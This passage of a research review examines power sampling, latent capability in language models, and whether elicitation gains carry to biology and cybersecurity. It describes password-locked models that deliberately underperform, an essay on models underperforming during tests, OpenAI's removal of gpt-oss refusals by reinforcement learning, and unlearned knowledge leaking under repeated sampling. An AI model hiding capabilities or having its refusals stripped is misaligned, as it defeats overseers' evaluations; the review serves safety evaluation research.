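Talwar and colleagues question whether existing methods sample from the power distribution at all. Power-SMC generates many partial answers in parallel and weights each by how well it fits the power distribution. When a few answers hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the rest. With 64 answers in parallel, the effective sample size fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and by the end the surviving answers had only six distinct beginnings among them. Changing the exponent made little difference to the likelihood of the output, although the likelihood of true samples from the power distribution should depend on it. Karan and Du's sampler tended to get stuck near one high-likelihood answer as the exponent grew.

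If these methods work by picking out likely text, a cruder way of picking it should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B generate 16 answers at low temperature, and every 64 tokens they kept the four most likely partial answers and copied them. This scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. Generating 16 complete answers and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token scored 67.2%.

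Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu defend the more elaborate approach. With equal token budgets, their sampler did better than choosing among complete low-temperature answers in five of six comparisons. The two findings are compatible, because choosing among finished answers is weaker than pruning while the model writes. Whether the sampler converges hardly matters to someone who only wants a high score, but the gains can't be credited to the power distribution if the samplers don't reach it.

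Getting closer to the power distribution can even make results worse. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model to match the distribution directly. The copy of the untuned Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers so short that the researchers reported no score for it. Each extra token multiplies a sequence's probability by a number no greater than one, so the distribution favors short answers. A bare five-token answer with an average probability of 0.5 per token is about 150,000 times as likely as a careful 300-token solution with an average of 0.95, and the exponent magnifies that ratio. Existing samplers avoid the collapse because they don't fully reach the power distribution.

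In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a separate bias towards short answers in Karan and Du's implementation. The implementation rewrites an answer only up to its current end, so an answer that gets shorter can't grow back within the same round of revision. Their correction lets every rewrite run to the full length allowed at that stage.

### Little left to sharpen

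In the same experiments, Power-SMC helped much less when the model had already had post-training. On MATH500, it raised the untuned Qwen2.5-7B by 31.6 points, from 39.0% to 70.6%, but raised Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model by only 3.8 points, from 73.1% to 76.9%. The tuned model with ordinary sampling still did better than the untuned model with Power-SMC. The gap between the two models was 34.1 points when both used ordinary sampling and 6.3 points when both used Power-SMC.

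Post-training has probably already done most of the sharpening. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. Power sampling moved its MATH500 score from 49.2% to 49.4%, while low-temperature sampling lowered it to 41.2%. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) tested the idea more directly by training a model to imitate its own sharpened output. The sampler added 12.4 points to the original model's score. The trained model kept 11.6 of those points with a single ordinary generation, and running the sampler on it added only 1.6 more.

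Programming is a partial exception. Theodoropoulos and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B that had evidently been post-trained, since it scored 72.7% on AIME 2024 and 2025 with standard sampling, while the base model scores about 20%. Karan and Du's sampler lowered this model's MATH500 score from 83.9% to 82.2% but raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 48.1% to 53.5%.

Their own method did better. It runs several samplers at different exponents and lets them exchange answers, so that those with low exponents explore and those with high exponents refine. It reached 88.0% on MATH500 and 78.3% on AIME, compared with 86.4% and 74.0% for further GRPO training. This is the best result so far for sampling against reinforcement learning, but it doesn't test the original premise. The GRPO run started from an already tuned model and added only 2.5 points on MATH500, so the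 sampler had only a small gain to match.

### When likely answers are wrong

Xiao and colleagues derived the condition under which sharpening helps on a given problem. Let P(α) be the chance that a draw from the power distribution with exponent α is correct. Then

dP/dα = P(α) × (1 − P(α)) × δ(α)

where δ(α) is the average log-probability of correct answers minus the average log-probability of wrong ones, with both averages taken under the power distribution. The first two factors are never negative, so the sign of δ decides the outcome. If correct answers are likelier on average, a slightly higher exponent helps. If wrong answers are likelier, it hurts.

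The sign can change as α grows, because the averages depend increasingly on the most likely answers. In the limit, only the most likely correct answer and the most likely wrong one matter. Accuracy on a problem can therefore rise with mild sharpening and fall with strong sharpening. Among 20 MATH500 problems, Xiao and colleagues found one on which the model did best at an exponent of 16 and another that it already solved every time at 2. Using an exponent of 4 for all 20 gave an average accuracy 17 points lower than using the best exponent for each problem.

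They also built a method that adjusts the exponent by checking whether answers that agree with each other are also more likely. It scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, above the 78.5% for GRPO. However, the method takes a majority vote over many samples, while the GRPO score is for a single attempt.

Sharpening and voting can also work against each other. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight answers to each problem from three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They compared an ordinary vote with one that weighted the answers as the power distribution would. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and test. In the worst case, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on a set of olympiad problems, weighting reduced accuracy from 34.1% to 15.7%, which is below the 21.5% scored by a single unweighted answer.

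Sharpening takes weight from the many moderately likely solutions that a vote adds up. In one setting that Yang, Sun and Ma examined, sharpening raised the total weight on correct answers from 0.433 to 0.464. But the strongest wrong answer gained more, so the correct answer went from leading it by 0.132 to trailing it by 0.072.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from real power sampling. The eight answers came from ordinary sampling, so an exponent of 4 meant weighting each by the cube of its probability. An answer 100 times as likely as another then gets a million times the weight, so the "vote" often amounts to choosing the most likely answer in the pool. All three models also seem to have already been tuned. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the score gains from two methods add up when the methods are combined.

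### How much is memory

MATH500 is a poor test for the models that produced the headline result. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given only the first 60% of each problem's text, reproduced the rest for more than half of the problems and gave the correct final answer for 53.6%. The general Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest for 21.2%, and the newer Qwen3 models showed similar signs of memorisation. Neither Qwen2.5 model reproduced any problems from AIME 2025 or from LiveMathBench, a set from May 2025.

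Memorisation can give the sampler stored solutions to find. It could also make reinforcement learning an easy standard to match, if the training does little more than retrieve those solutions too. Researchers disagree about whether such retrieval explains why random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 almost as much as correct ones.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches the model into retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) counters that researchers have documented contamination only in test sets such as MATH500. That may help defend a theory of how the training works, but it doesn't make MATH500 scores reliable. Other papers put more weight on what the model could already do. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026)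 argues that random rewards help when the prompt already leads the model to produce some useful behaviour that training can reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open but reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain all of power sampling's gain. On MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B gained 3.5 points over sampling at temperature 0.6, slightly more than either Qwen3 model, even though researchers found that a larger Llama model had memorised little of the test. Qwen2.5-7B also improved on AIME 2026, whose problems were written too late for it to have memorised them. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu found that it scored 8.2% with Karan and Du's sampler, up from 5.7% at low temperature. None of these studies tested the role of memorisation directly by comparing the gains on MATH500 problems that a model can reproduce with the gains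 on those it can't.

### Conditions for the premise

Nobody in this literature has tested a large base model. The largest untuned model in these experiments has about 8 billion parameters and the largest tuned one about 9 billion, and Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu list larger models as an open question. The results for Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion parameters are too similar to suggest a trend. For small models, the evidence supports the claim that sampling alone comes close to reinforcement learning under these conditions:

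1. The model has had little or no post-training. The evidence for this is strong in mathematics and weaker in programming, where some tuned models still gained several points.
2. Individual correct solutions are likelier than individual wrong ones. This varies from problem to problem, and nobody can check it directly without knowing the answers.
3. A good answer is fairly short. The successes are mostly on problems that take a few hundred tokens, and both repetition and missing answers became more common on AIME.
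4. The reinforcement learning in the comparison was modest. Sampling came within a few points of a GRPO run that barely changed the length of answers, and fell about 10 points short of runs that taught longer reasoning.
5. The user needs one answer and will not take a vote over sharpened ones.
6. The baseline is sampling at temperature 1. Against low temperature, which costs nothing extra, the repeatable gain on MATH500 is five to eight points for Qwen2.5-7B.

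## What a better sampler shows about latent capability

Karan and Du concluded that ordinary sampling hides much of what base models can do in a single attempt. If so, these models have latent capability, meaning performance that the weights can give under some affordable form of elicitation but do not show in ordinary use. The argument from the scores to that conclusion has four steps:

1. Power sampling does not change the model's weights.
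2. It uses no outside data and no outside judge of which answers are right.
3. The higher score therefore comes from the weights plus extra computation.
4. A score under standard sampling therefore understates what the weights can do.

Each step is roughly true, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds until we say what "can do" means.

### What comes in from outside

Nobody disputes that the weights stay fixed. It is less clear why that should matter, because training can lead to the same place. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, consider a developer who uses reinforcement learning to turn a base model p into a new model q. The only reward for an answer x is its log-probability under p. To keep q close to p, the developer subtracts a penalty, which is β times a standard measure of the distance between the two distributions.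 The best possible q is then

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(log p(x) / β) = p(x)^(1 + 1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, so β = 1/3 gives the usual exponent of 4.

Tomihari and Sato also tried a kind of training that needs less compute. They drew power samples for 500 MATH problems outside the test set and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate them. On MATH500, the fine-tuned model scored 64.3% with standard sampling and 72.2% at low temperature. The original model scored 50.8% and 68.3% under the same settings, and 71.4% with power sampling. The fine-tuning changed the weights without using any information about which solutions were correct. The argument therefore depends on whether a method adds information about the answers, which it can do with or without changing the weights.

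Power sampling adds very little information from outside the base model. Karan and Du picked the exponent and the drafting temperature because they worked well on the tests. But choosing the best of eight settings by score passes at most three bits of information from the answer key to the sampler, far too little to encode the solutions to 500 problems.

The experimenters also supply the assumption that likely text tends to be correct. Tomihari and Sato tested how much depends on it by applying power sampling to a copy of the model with random weights. The average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy stayed at 0%. This was an easy control to pass, because a network with random weights writes gibberish. Still, it shows that the sampler adds no mathematical ability of its own, and that pursuing likelihood improves accuracy only where pretraining has tied likelihood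 to correctness.

### What extra computation can add

The higher score takes more computation. Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as ordinary generation, where N is the number of resampling steps per block, T is the length of the answer and B is the length of a block. On MATH500, the multiplier is about nine. It grows with the length of the answer, so at the same settings a 6,000-token answer would require about 78 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

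*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a model gets better at mathematics using only its own output, the gain is computational and adds no information. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing data cannot create information about whatever the data came from. Similarly, a large number completely determines its prime factors, yet finding them can take an enormous amount of work. For a language model, computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows a method that does it efficiently for every model.

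Huang and colleagues also measure how difficult the search is. Their "coverage coefficient" is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.01 on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws complete answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Karan and Du's sampler, which can keep a good beginning and redraw the rest. But it is still generally true that sharpening is practical when the model already gives its best answers a reasonable probability, and can be hopeless when it doesn't.

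Favoring likely answers helps only when those answers are also good. Huang and colleagues drew up to 50 answers per problem from a range of models and kept the most likely one. This beat a single standard sample on every combination of model and task they tried, but on some combinations accuracy fell as they drew more answers. Sometimes the model was poor at the task, so its probabilities were a bad guide to which answers were correct. In other cases, the most likely answers were short and left out the reasoning.

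### Why "can produce it" is not enough

The main objection to the concept of latent capability is that it may be too broad. A language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so if a capability is latent whenever the weights could produce a correct answer, almost every model has almost every capability in latent form.

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* describes an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random from the whole vocabulary. UNIFORM could in principle write out any proof or program, but its chance of producing any particular long answer is negligible, and Harding and Sharadin think very few claims about its abilities are true.

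Real results can have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues report that 50 samples almost always included a correct answer, for every model and task they tested. But one task has yes-or-no answers and others are multiple choice. The chance that 50 random guesses among four options would all be wrong is less than one in a million, so on those tasks the finding is no evidence that the models could solve the problems.

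Training raises a similar problem, because a developer with enough examples can teach a network a skill it never had. Success after training therefore doesn't show whether the skill was already in the weights or was added by the training.

### A definition with a budget

A definition that states a cost avoids these problems. Let S(m) be the expected score of a fixed set of weights on a task when someone uses elicitation method m. Then define

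C(b) = the largest S(m) over all methods m that cost at most b

The latent capability at budget b is C(b) minus the score in ordinary use. For UNIFORM, C(b) is practically zero at every feasible budget on any task with long answers. For a real model, C(b) never falls as b grows, because a larger budget still allows every method that a smaller one does.

The scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 illustrate this. Standard sampling scored 49.6%. Low-temperature sampling takes no more compute and scored 69.0%, so C(b) was at least 69.0% with the compute for a single answer. Power sampling raised that lower bound to 74.8% with about nine times the compute, and majority voting raised it to 78.9% with sixteen times, so no single number here is the capability of the weights.

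The definition needs to exclude methods that give the model the answers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues illustrate the distinction with translating French words. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is a fair way to test the ability, but putting a French-English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies what the test is supposed to measure.

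Training is harder to judge, since it can bring out an existing skill or teach a new one. One way to tell the difference is to measure how much information the training adds. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count* proposes measuring the generalizable information a model picks up during training. When training brings out an existing capability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of the model's best performance, whereas teaching a new capability takes more. If this measure holds up, an elicitation budget could limit the information in the training data as well as the computing time, and a large gain from very little information would be good evidence that the model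 already had the skill.

An average score can also hide how reliable the model is. A C(b) of 50% could mean that the model always solves half the problems, or that it solves every problem half the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) addresses this by sorting problems by the model's chance of solving each one within a computing budget. If that chance is below a tiny threshold, the problem counts as impossible for the model. If it is above a higher threshold, δ, the model counts as reliably capable of solving the problem, which excludes lucky guesses. The budgeted definition can use the same idea by letting S(m) be the share of problems that the model solves at least, say, 90% of the time.

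### How this compares with a philosophical account

Harding and Sharadin start from a traditional analysis of human ability, on which a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. They adapt it to models without claiming that models literally try. On their version, a model can do a task if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. To check the explanation, they suggest changing the input. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34 because it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not.

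On this account, the model is the function that turns tokens into scores for the next token. The sampler is a background condition, like the light in which an appraiser examines a vase. Poor light can make a good appraiser fail without taking away the skill. Harding and Sharadin list changes to the sampling procedure among the things that can raise a model's performance without changing its capabilities, which supports the fourth step of the argument. But they add that scaffolding can become complex enough to amount to a new model, and that the boundary is largely a matter of convention. Power sampling seems to be a background condition, because it only calls the same function repeatedly and compares the probabilities it returns.

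The two definitions differ on memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin would not accept a recited solution as evidence that a model can solve problems of that kind, so some of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 might not count. The budgeted definition counts every correct answer, however the model reached it. Which definition is better depends on what we want to assess. Recitation is misleading about how a model will do on new problems, but a memorised procedure for causing harm works as well as one the model has derived.

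The two definitions also treat refusals differently. Harding and Sharadin set aside outputs that don't attempt the task, but warn that success on the few remaining attempts is weaker evidence. Under the budgeted definition, a refusal counts as a failure until someone spends part of the budget on a method that gets past it. Harding and Sharadin's definition is therefore more informative about what is in the model, and the budgeted one about what a person with given resources could get out of it. But Harding and Sharadin's definition doesn't specify the resources needed, which is a serious omission for judging risk.

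### A lower bound and never a ceiling

Any method that stays within a budget b scores no higher than C(b). So, leaving aside measurement error, a score from power sampling is a lower bound on what the weights can do within that budget. It isn't an upper bound, because another method might do better. Two small examples, which treat each answer as a single sequence, show how far below C(b) power sampling can score.

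Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.2, one wrong answer has 0.3, and five other wrong answers have 0.1 each. Raising each probability to the power α = 4 gives weights of 0.0016 for the correct answer, 0.0081 for the most likely wrong answer, and 0.0005 for the other five combined. The chance of a correct answer falls from 20% to about 16% (0.0016 / 0.0102), and the chance of the most likely wrong answer rises from 30% to about 79%.

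With α = 2, accuracy rises to 22%, because mild sharpening mostly takes probability from the five unlikely answers. With α = 3, it falls back to 20%. Tomihari and Sato prove that the rate at which accuracy changes with α equals the covariance between correctness and log-probability under the sharpened distribution, which is another form of Xiao and colleagues' condition. Here the covariance starts positive and turns negative just before α = 2, as the strong wrong answer comes to dominate. A tester who tried only the standard exponent would conclude that sharpening doesn't help on this problem.

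Now suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.001 and nine wrong answers share the rest equally, with 0.111 each. With α = 4, the chance of a correct answer drops to less than one in a billion. But 1,000 ordinary attempts would include the correct answer with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If something can recognise the correct answer, such as a program that runs the code, then C(b) for a budget of 1,000 attempts is at least 63%. If nothing can, there is no way to pick the correct answer out from the 999 or so wrong ones. Anyone who states a budget therefore also has to say whether it includes a way of checking answers.

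A model's score with one power sampler isn't even an upper limit on what power sampling can elicit from it. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that Karan and Du's sampler wastes much of its computation because it picks restart points evenly along the text, while the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few clusters of tokens where the model is uncertain. Their method, like that of Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, concentrates on those uncertain points. Theodoropoulos and colleagues use samplers that exchange answers, which lets a strongly sharpened sampler jump to a better region that it could otherwise reach only through unlikely text. Each such improvement can raise the lower bound on a model's capability without any change to its weights.

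### Abilities that a test can miss

Power sampling is good at finding unreliable ability. In these cases, the model assigns a correct solution more probability than any single wrong one but less than all the wrong ones combined, so one ordinary attempt often fails. Most of Karan and Du's gains on MATH500 seem to come from such cases.

The example with a probability of 0.001 describes a rare ability. The model can produce a correct answer, but individual wrong answers are much more likely. Repeated attempts, combined with a way to check the answers, will find the correct one, while sharpening makes it harder to find.

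A model may also have an ability that it almost never uses under ordinary prompts, so that neither sharpening nor any reasonable number of attempts brings it out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such knowledge in three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They posed roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and drew 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was correct from the model's internal activity. The classifier ranked correct answers above wrong ones more accurately than any score based on the model's output probabilities, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for Gemma.

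For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. That suggests the true answer had a probability below about 0.3% per attempt. Power sampling with α = 4 would make such an answer even less likely if any single wrong answer had a probability of 2% or more. But the classifier could rank the true answer only because the researchers had added it to the list. A person who already has the answer gains little from a model that can recognise it, so this is better evidence of hidden knowledge than of a usable capability.

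The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues presented in 2024 come closer to a usable hidden skill. The researchers trained models to do their best on tasks such as programming and mathematics only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. Showing the model a few worked examples in the prompt did not work, but fine-tuning it on a few good examples often did. When answers were long, a single example was often enough to restore most of the performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one type of problem usually restored performance on the others too.

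Reinforcement learning still worked in many cases when the researchers had no good examples and could only mark answers right or wrong. It failed when the model, by default, almost never produced a good answer to reward. GRPO has the same difficulty when every answer in a problem's group is wrong.

The study predates power sampling, but sharpening would probably yield mostly more typical weak answers from a locked model, because without the password the model gives high probability to the weak answers it has learned to imitate. Yet C(b) is high even for a small budget, because one training example can unlock the model. A tester who used only samplers could get consistently poor scores from several of them and badly underestimate what the weights can do.

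It is uncertain how often such skills occur naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately created theirs by training the model to perform well with the password, and they warn that this may have made the skills unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the skills as models locked afterwards. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) have since developed another way to train models with password-protected skills, so that researchers can test elicitation techniques on them.

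### What a ceiling would take

People who assess risk would like an upper bound on what a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces a number the model will not exceed in a particular deployment. A score provides such a bound only under further assumptions, and the essay distinguishes two sets of them.

Testers can bound what people could get out of a model only if they are at least as skilled and well resourced as the attackers they stand in for. To bound what the model might do of its own accord, the developer has to list the ways it could underperform during the test, then argue that training has removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. The list should include deliberate underperformance and imitation of humans, since a model that copies how people do a task may miss strategies that suit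 it better. Redwood Research treats the strength of such arguments as a messy empirical matter.

Under the budgeted definition, these are arguments that no method within budget b would do much better than the ones the testers tried. They are easiest to make when the model and its surroundings stay fixed. They get harder when methods can improve after the test, because the testers then have to account for anything machine-learning researchers might develop later. Hofstätter and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release. Karan and Du, for example, published power sampling about a year after Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models.

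## Whether the gains carry over to biology and cybersecurity tasks

No published study appears to have tried power sampling, or simpler methods that pick out a model's most likely answer, on a test of hazardous knowledge, virology or cyberattacks, so any gain on such tasks is unmeasured. The closest test is GPQA, which includes some biology questions. Talwar and colleagues found that Power-SMC scored within 1.5 points of low-temperature sampling on GPQA for all three models they tested.

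Developers' own tests don't show whether the gains carry over to biology and cybersecurity tasks. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), testers ran each model three times on questions about virology, pathogens and molecular biology, always at its recommended sampling settings. Repeating a test this way shows how much the score varies by chance, but not how it would change with a different sampler.

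The closest evidence comes from OpenAI researchers, who tried hard to raise one model's biology and cybersecurity scores, mainly by training it but also by sampling from it more.

### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated the worst that someone could do with the larger model by training a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

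They first removed the refusals with a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA.

For biology, they continued the reinforcement learning with a web browser. The training data included public biology questions, material on practical laboratory know-how, and protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for gpt-oss to find. They added the faulty protocols because gpt-oss trailed human experts most at finding errors.

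The results varied by test. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. It fell short of experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point higher than a version of o3 without refusals on a test of tacit knowledge, but lower on the other three internal tests. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

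The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on most of the tests another open model came close to gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues did not give DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking the same training, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from those models.

For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden string. The model worked in a terminal with standard hacking tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained the solutions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

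Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browser access. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, because the original model never refused the cyber tasks, and in 74% of attempts the retrained one didn't try to browse. The retrained model failed mostly for general reasons, such as waiting on slow commands, mishandling tools and giving up too early on promising ideas.

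### What extra sampling added

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether using more computation when answering would help. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, they had the model answer each question many times independently and took the most common choice. The score did not rise with the number of attempts.

A vote corrects mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. A vote over many attempts will almost always be right if the model picks the right option 60% of the time, but almost always wrong if it picks the right option 30% of the time and one wrong option 50% of the time. If voting leaves the average score flat, the model may be giving nearly the same answer every time, or voting may gain about as many questions as it loses.

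In the cyber tasks, having the model propose several next commands at each step and choose the best one itself added at most four percentage points. Training it on successful attempts by a precursor of o3 also added at most four points.

Starting over many times helped more, at least in projection. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's results on professional challenges:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^c)

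This is the ordinary pass@k formula with an extra exponent, c, which allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the challenges. If c were 0.5, those 367 attempts would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones.

That number is very rough. The formula assumes that every challenge is equally hard, and its result always approaches 100% with enough attempts. If the model had no chance on a third of the challenges, it would never reach 75%. The number of attempts also matters more in some attacks than in others. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make hundreds of attempts, while someone attacking a live network would risk discovery with each one.

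These results leave open what a sampler could do for a base model. Gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and Wallace and colleagues did not expect large general gains from more of it. Sampling methods have also added little to other heavily trained models, even in mathematics, whereas majority voting greatly improved the untuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Gpt-oss's lack of improvement could be due to the subject, the earlier training or both. Distinguishing between these explanations would require giving a model the same biology test before and after post-training.

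### Missing knowledge and faulty reasoning

A model may fail a biology question because its weights lack a fact it needs, or because it has the facts but reasons badly from them. Sampling can help only with the second problem.

Suppose a question depends on the temperature at which one laboratory stores a reagent, and the training data doesn't include this fact. The model will spread its probability over temperatures that are common elsewhere. Power sampling would make it give the most common one nearly every time, which is correct only if this laboratory follows the usual practice. The answers would become more consistent, but the model would have no more information about the laboratory.

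Wallace and colleagues point out that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge of the world than on reasoning, so further pretraining might help an attacker in ways that reinforcement learning does not. Some of their test questions clearly depend on such knowledge, since answering them may require tracking down a paper's author or knowing people in the field. A browser can retrieve this information, whereas a sampler can draw only on what is already in the model.

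It is hard to tell from scores alone how much knowledge a model lacks. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data was not reduced in the same way. Halving the data evidently did not leave a large gap in what these tests measure.

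McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models up to 10 million tokens per task on HealthBench, a test of clinical conversations that usually allows about 16,000 tokens. The average score rose by only 0.3 points. They suggest that the models may lack the necessary knowledge, but that the grading or the test set-up could also explain the result.

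However, dividing the same budget among ten separate attempts produced at least one good answer in 78% of conversations, compared with 50% for a single long attempt. Some of that increase comes from having ten chances. Still, the models could often write a better answer than their first, so missing knowledge can't explain all their failures.

In other biology tasks, reasoning is more clearly the obstacle. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested eight models that could use software tools. Some got perfect scores on programming a laboratory robot and on designing DNA fragments for assembly, which both have published protocols. The models did worst on disguising a DNA sequence from synthesis companies' screening software, a task with no published method. Several of the newest models refused that task almost entirely, so their ability on it is unclear. A method that improved reasoning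 might matter more there than on tasks where models already follow published instructions well.

Troubleshooting is also much like the mathematics problems on which power sampling does well. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model is given a description of an experiment that went wrong and has to identify the cause. The answer is short but takes several steps to reach, and a bad first guess can ruin the steps that follow. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu argue that the power distribution's bias towards "planning ahead" is most valuable when a few early choices decide whether an answer succeeds.

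A better first answer would also matter more in biology than in programming, because a programmer can run a hundred candidate solutions and keep one that works, while testing a hundred laboratory protocols would take a lot of time and material. Power sampling doesn't require such testing, and Karan and Du suggest that better use of base models could extend reasoning to tasks where answers can't be checked automatically.

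The diagnosis a model rates most likely may be wrong, though. Experts wrote the protocols in OpenAI's troubleshooting test from their own laboratory work and made sure they were not available online. A model that assigns higher probability to familiar text will tend to diagnose the failures that textbooks discuss most. If the real cause is unusual, power sampling would make the model repeat the same mistake more often, and a user who asked twice could mistake the agreement between the answers for confirmation.

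### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, such as private data or information about weapons. Testers usually check the result with greedy decoding, which produces only one answer per question. But the weights sometimes still contain a fact that the model no longer gives in ordinary use.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, drew 200 answers per question and estimated how much the most revealing of k answers would give away. In one test, they asked a small Llama model about fictional authors it had been taught about and then made to forget. After unlearning with NPO, a common method, a single answer revealed the supposedly forgotten fact for 21% of questions, and at least one of 128 answers did so for 75%.

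Much of that rise reflects lucky guesses, and perhaps lenient scoring, rather than recovered knowledge. A control model that had never seen the facts rose from 17% to 62% under the same conditions. The scores exceeded the control's by about 4 points with one answer and 12 points with 128. Another method, BLUR-NPO, stayed below the control throughout.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also used the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Their free-text version is more informative, because repeated guessing among four options soon hits the correct one. On the free-text questions, a model treated with an unlearning method called RMU revealed more as the number of answers grew, but only with highly random sampling. It revealed almost nothing when sampling was restricted to the most likely tokens. A model treated with NPO revealed nothing, but it wrote gibberish,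 so the training had damaged more than the targeted knowledge.

Power sampling favours likely text, so it could hide the leaks that appeared with random sampling, depending on what the model says instead of the forgotten fact. But Reisizadeh and colleagues found that once a model happens to produce the first token of a forgotten answer, it often assigns very high probability to the rest, which gives the leaked answer the kind of continuation that power sampling favours.

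Suppose the forgotten answer has a total probability of 0.05, and the rest of it is nearly certain once its first token is chosen. The other 0.95 goes to evasive answers that all begin with the same word and then divide evenly into 1,000 wordings. Low-temperature sampling at α = 4 would choose the first token of the forgotten answer less than once in 100,000 attempts. The power distribution at the same α would give the forgotten answer more than 99.9% of the time, because each evasive wording has a probability below 0.001. If the model always used the same evasive wording, the power distribution would suppress the forgotten answer as much as low-temperature sampling does. Nobody seems to have tested which case is closer to real unlearned models.

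Prompting may be a simpler way to recover such knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that emphasises a question's key words. It recovered 31% to 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average across six unlearning methods, substantially more than repeated sampling did. The forgotten answer often became the model's top answer again.

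### Cyber tasks reward longer attempts

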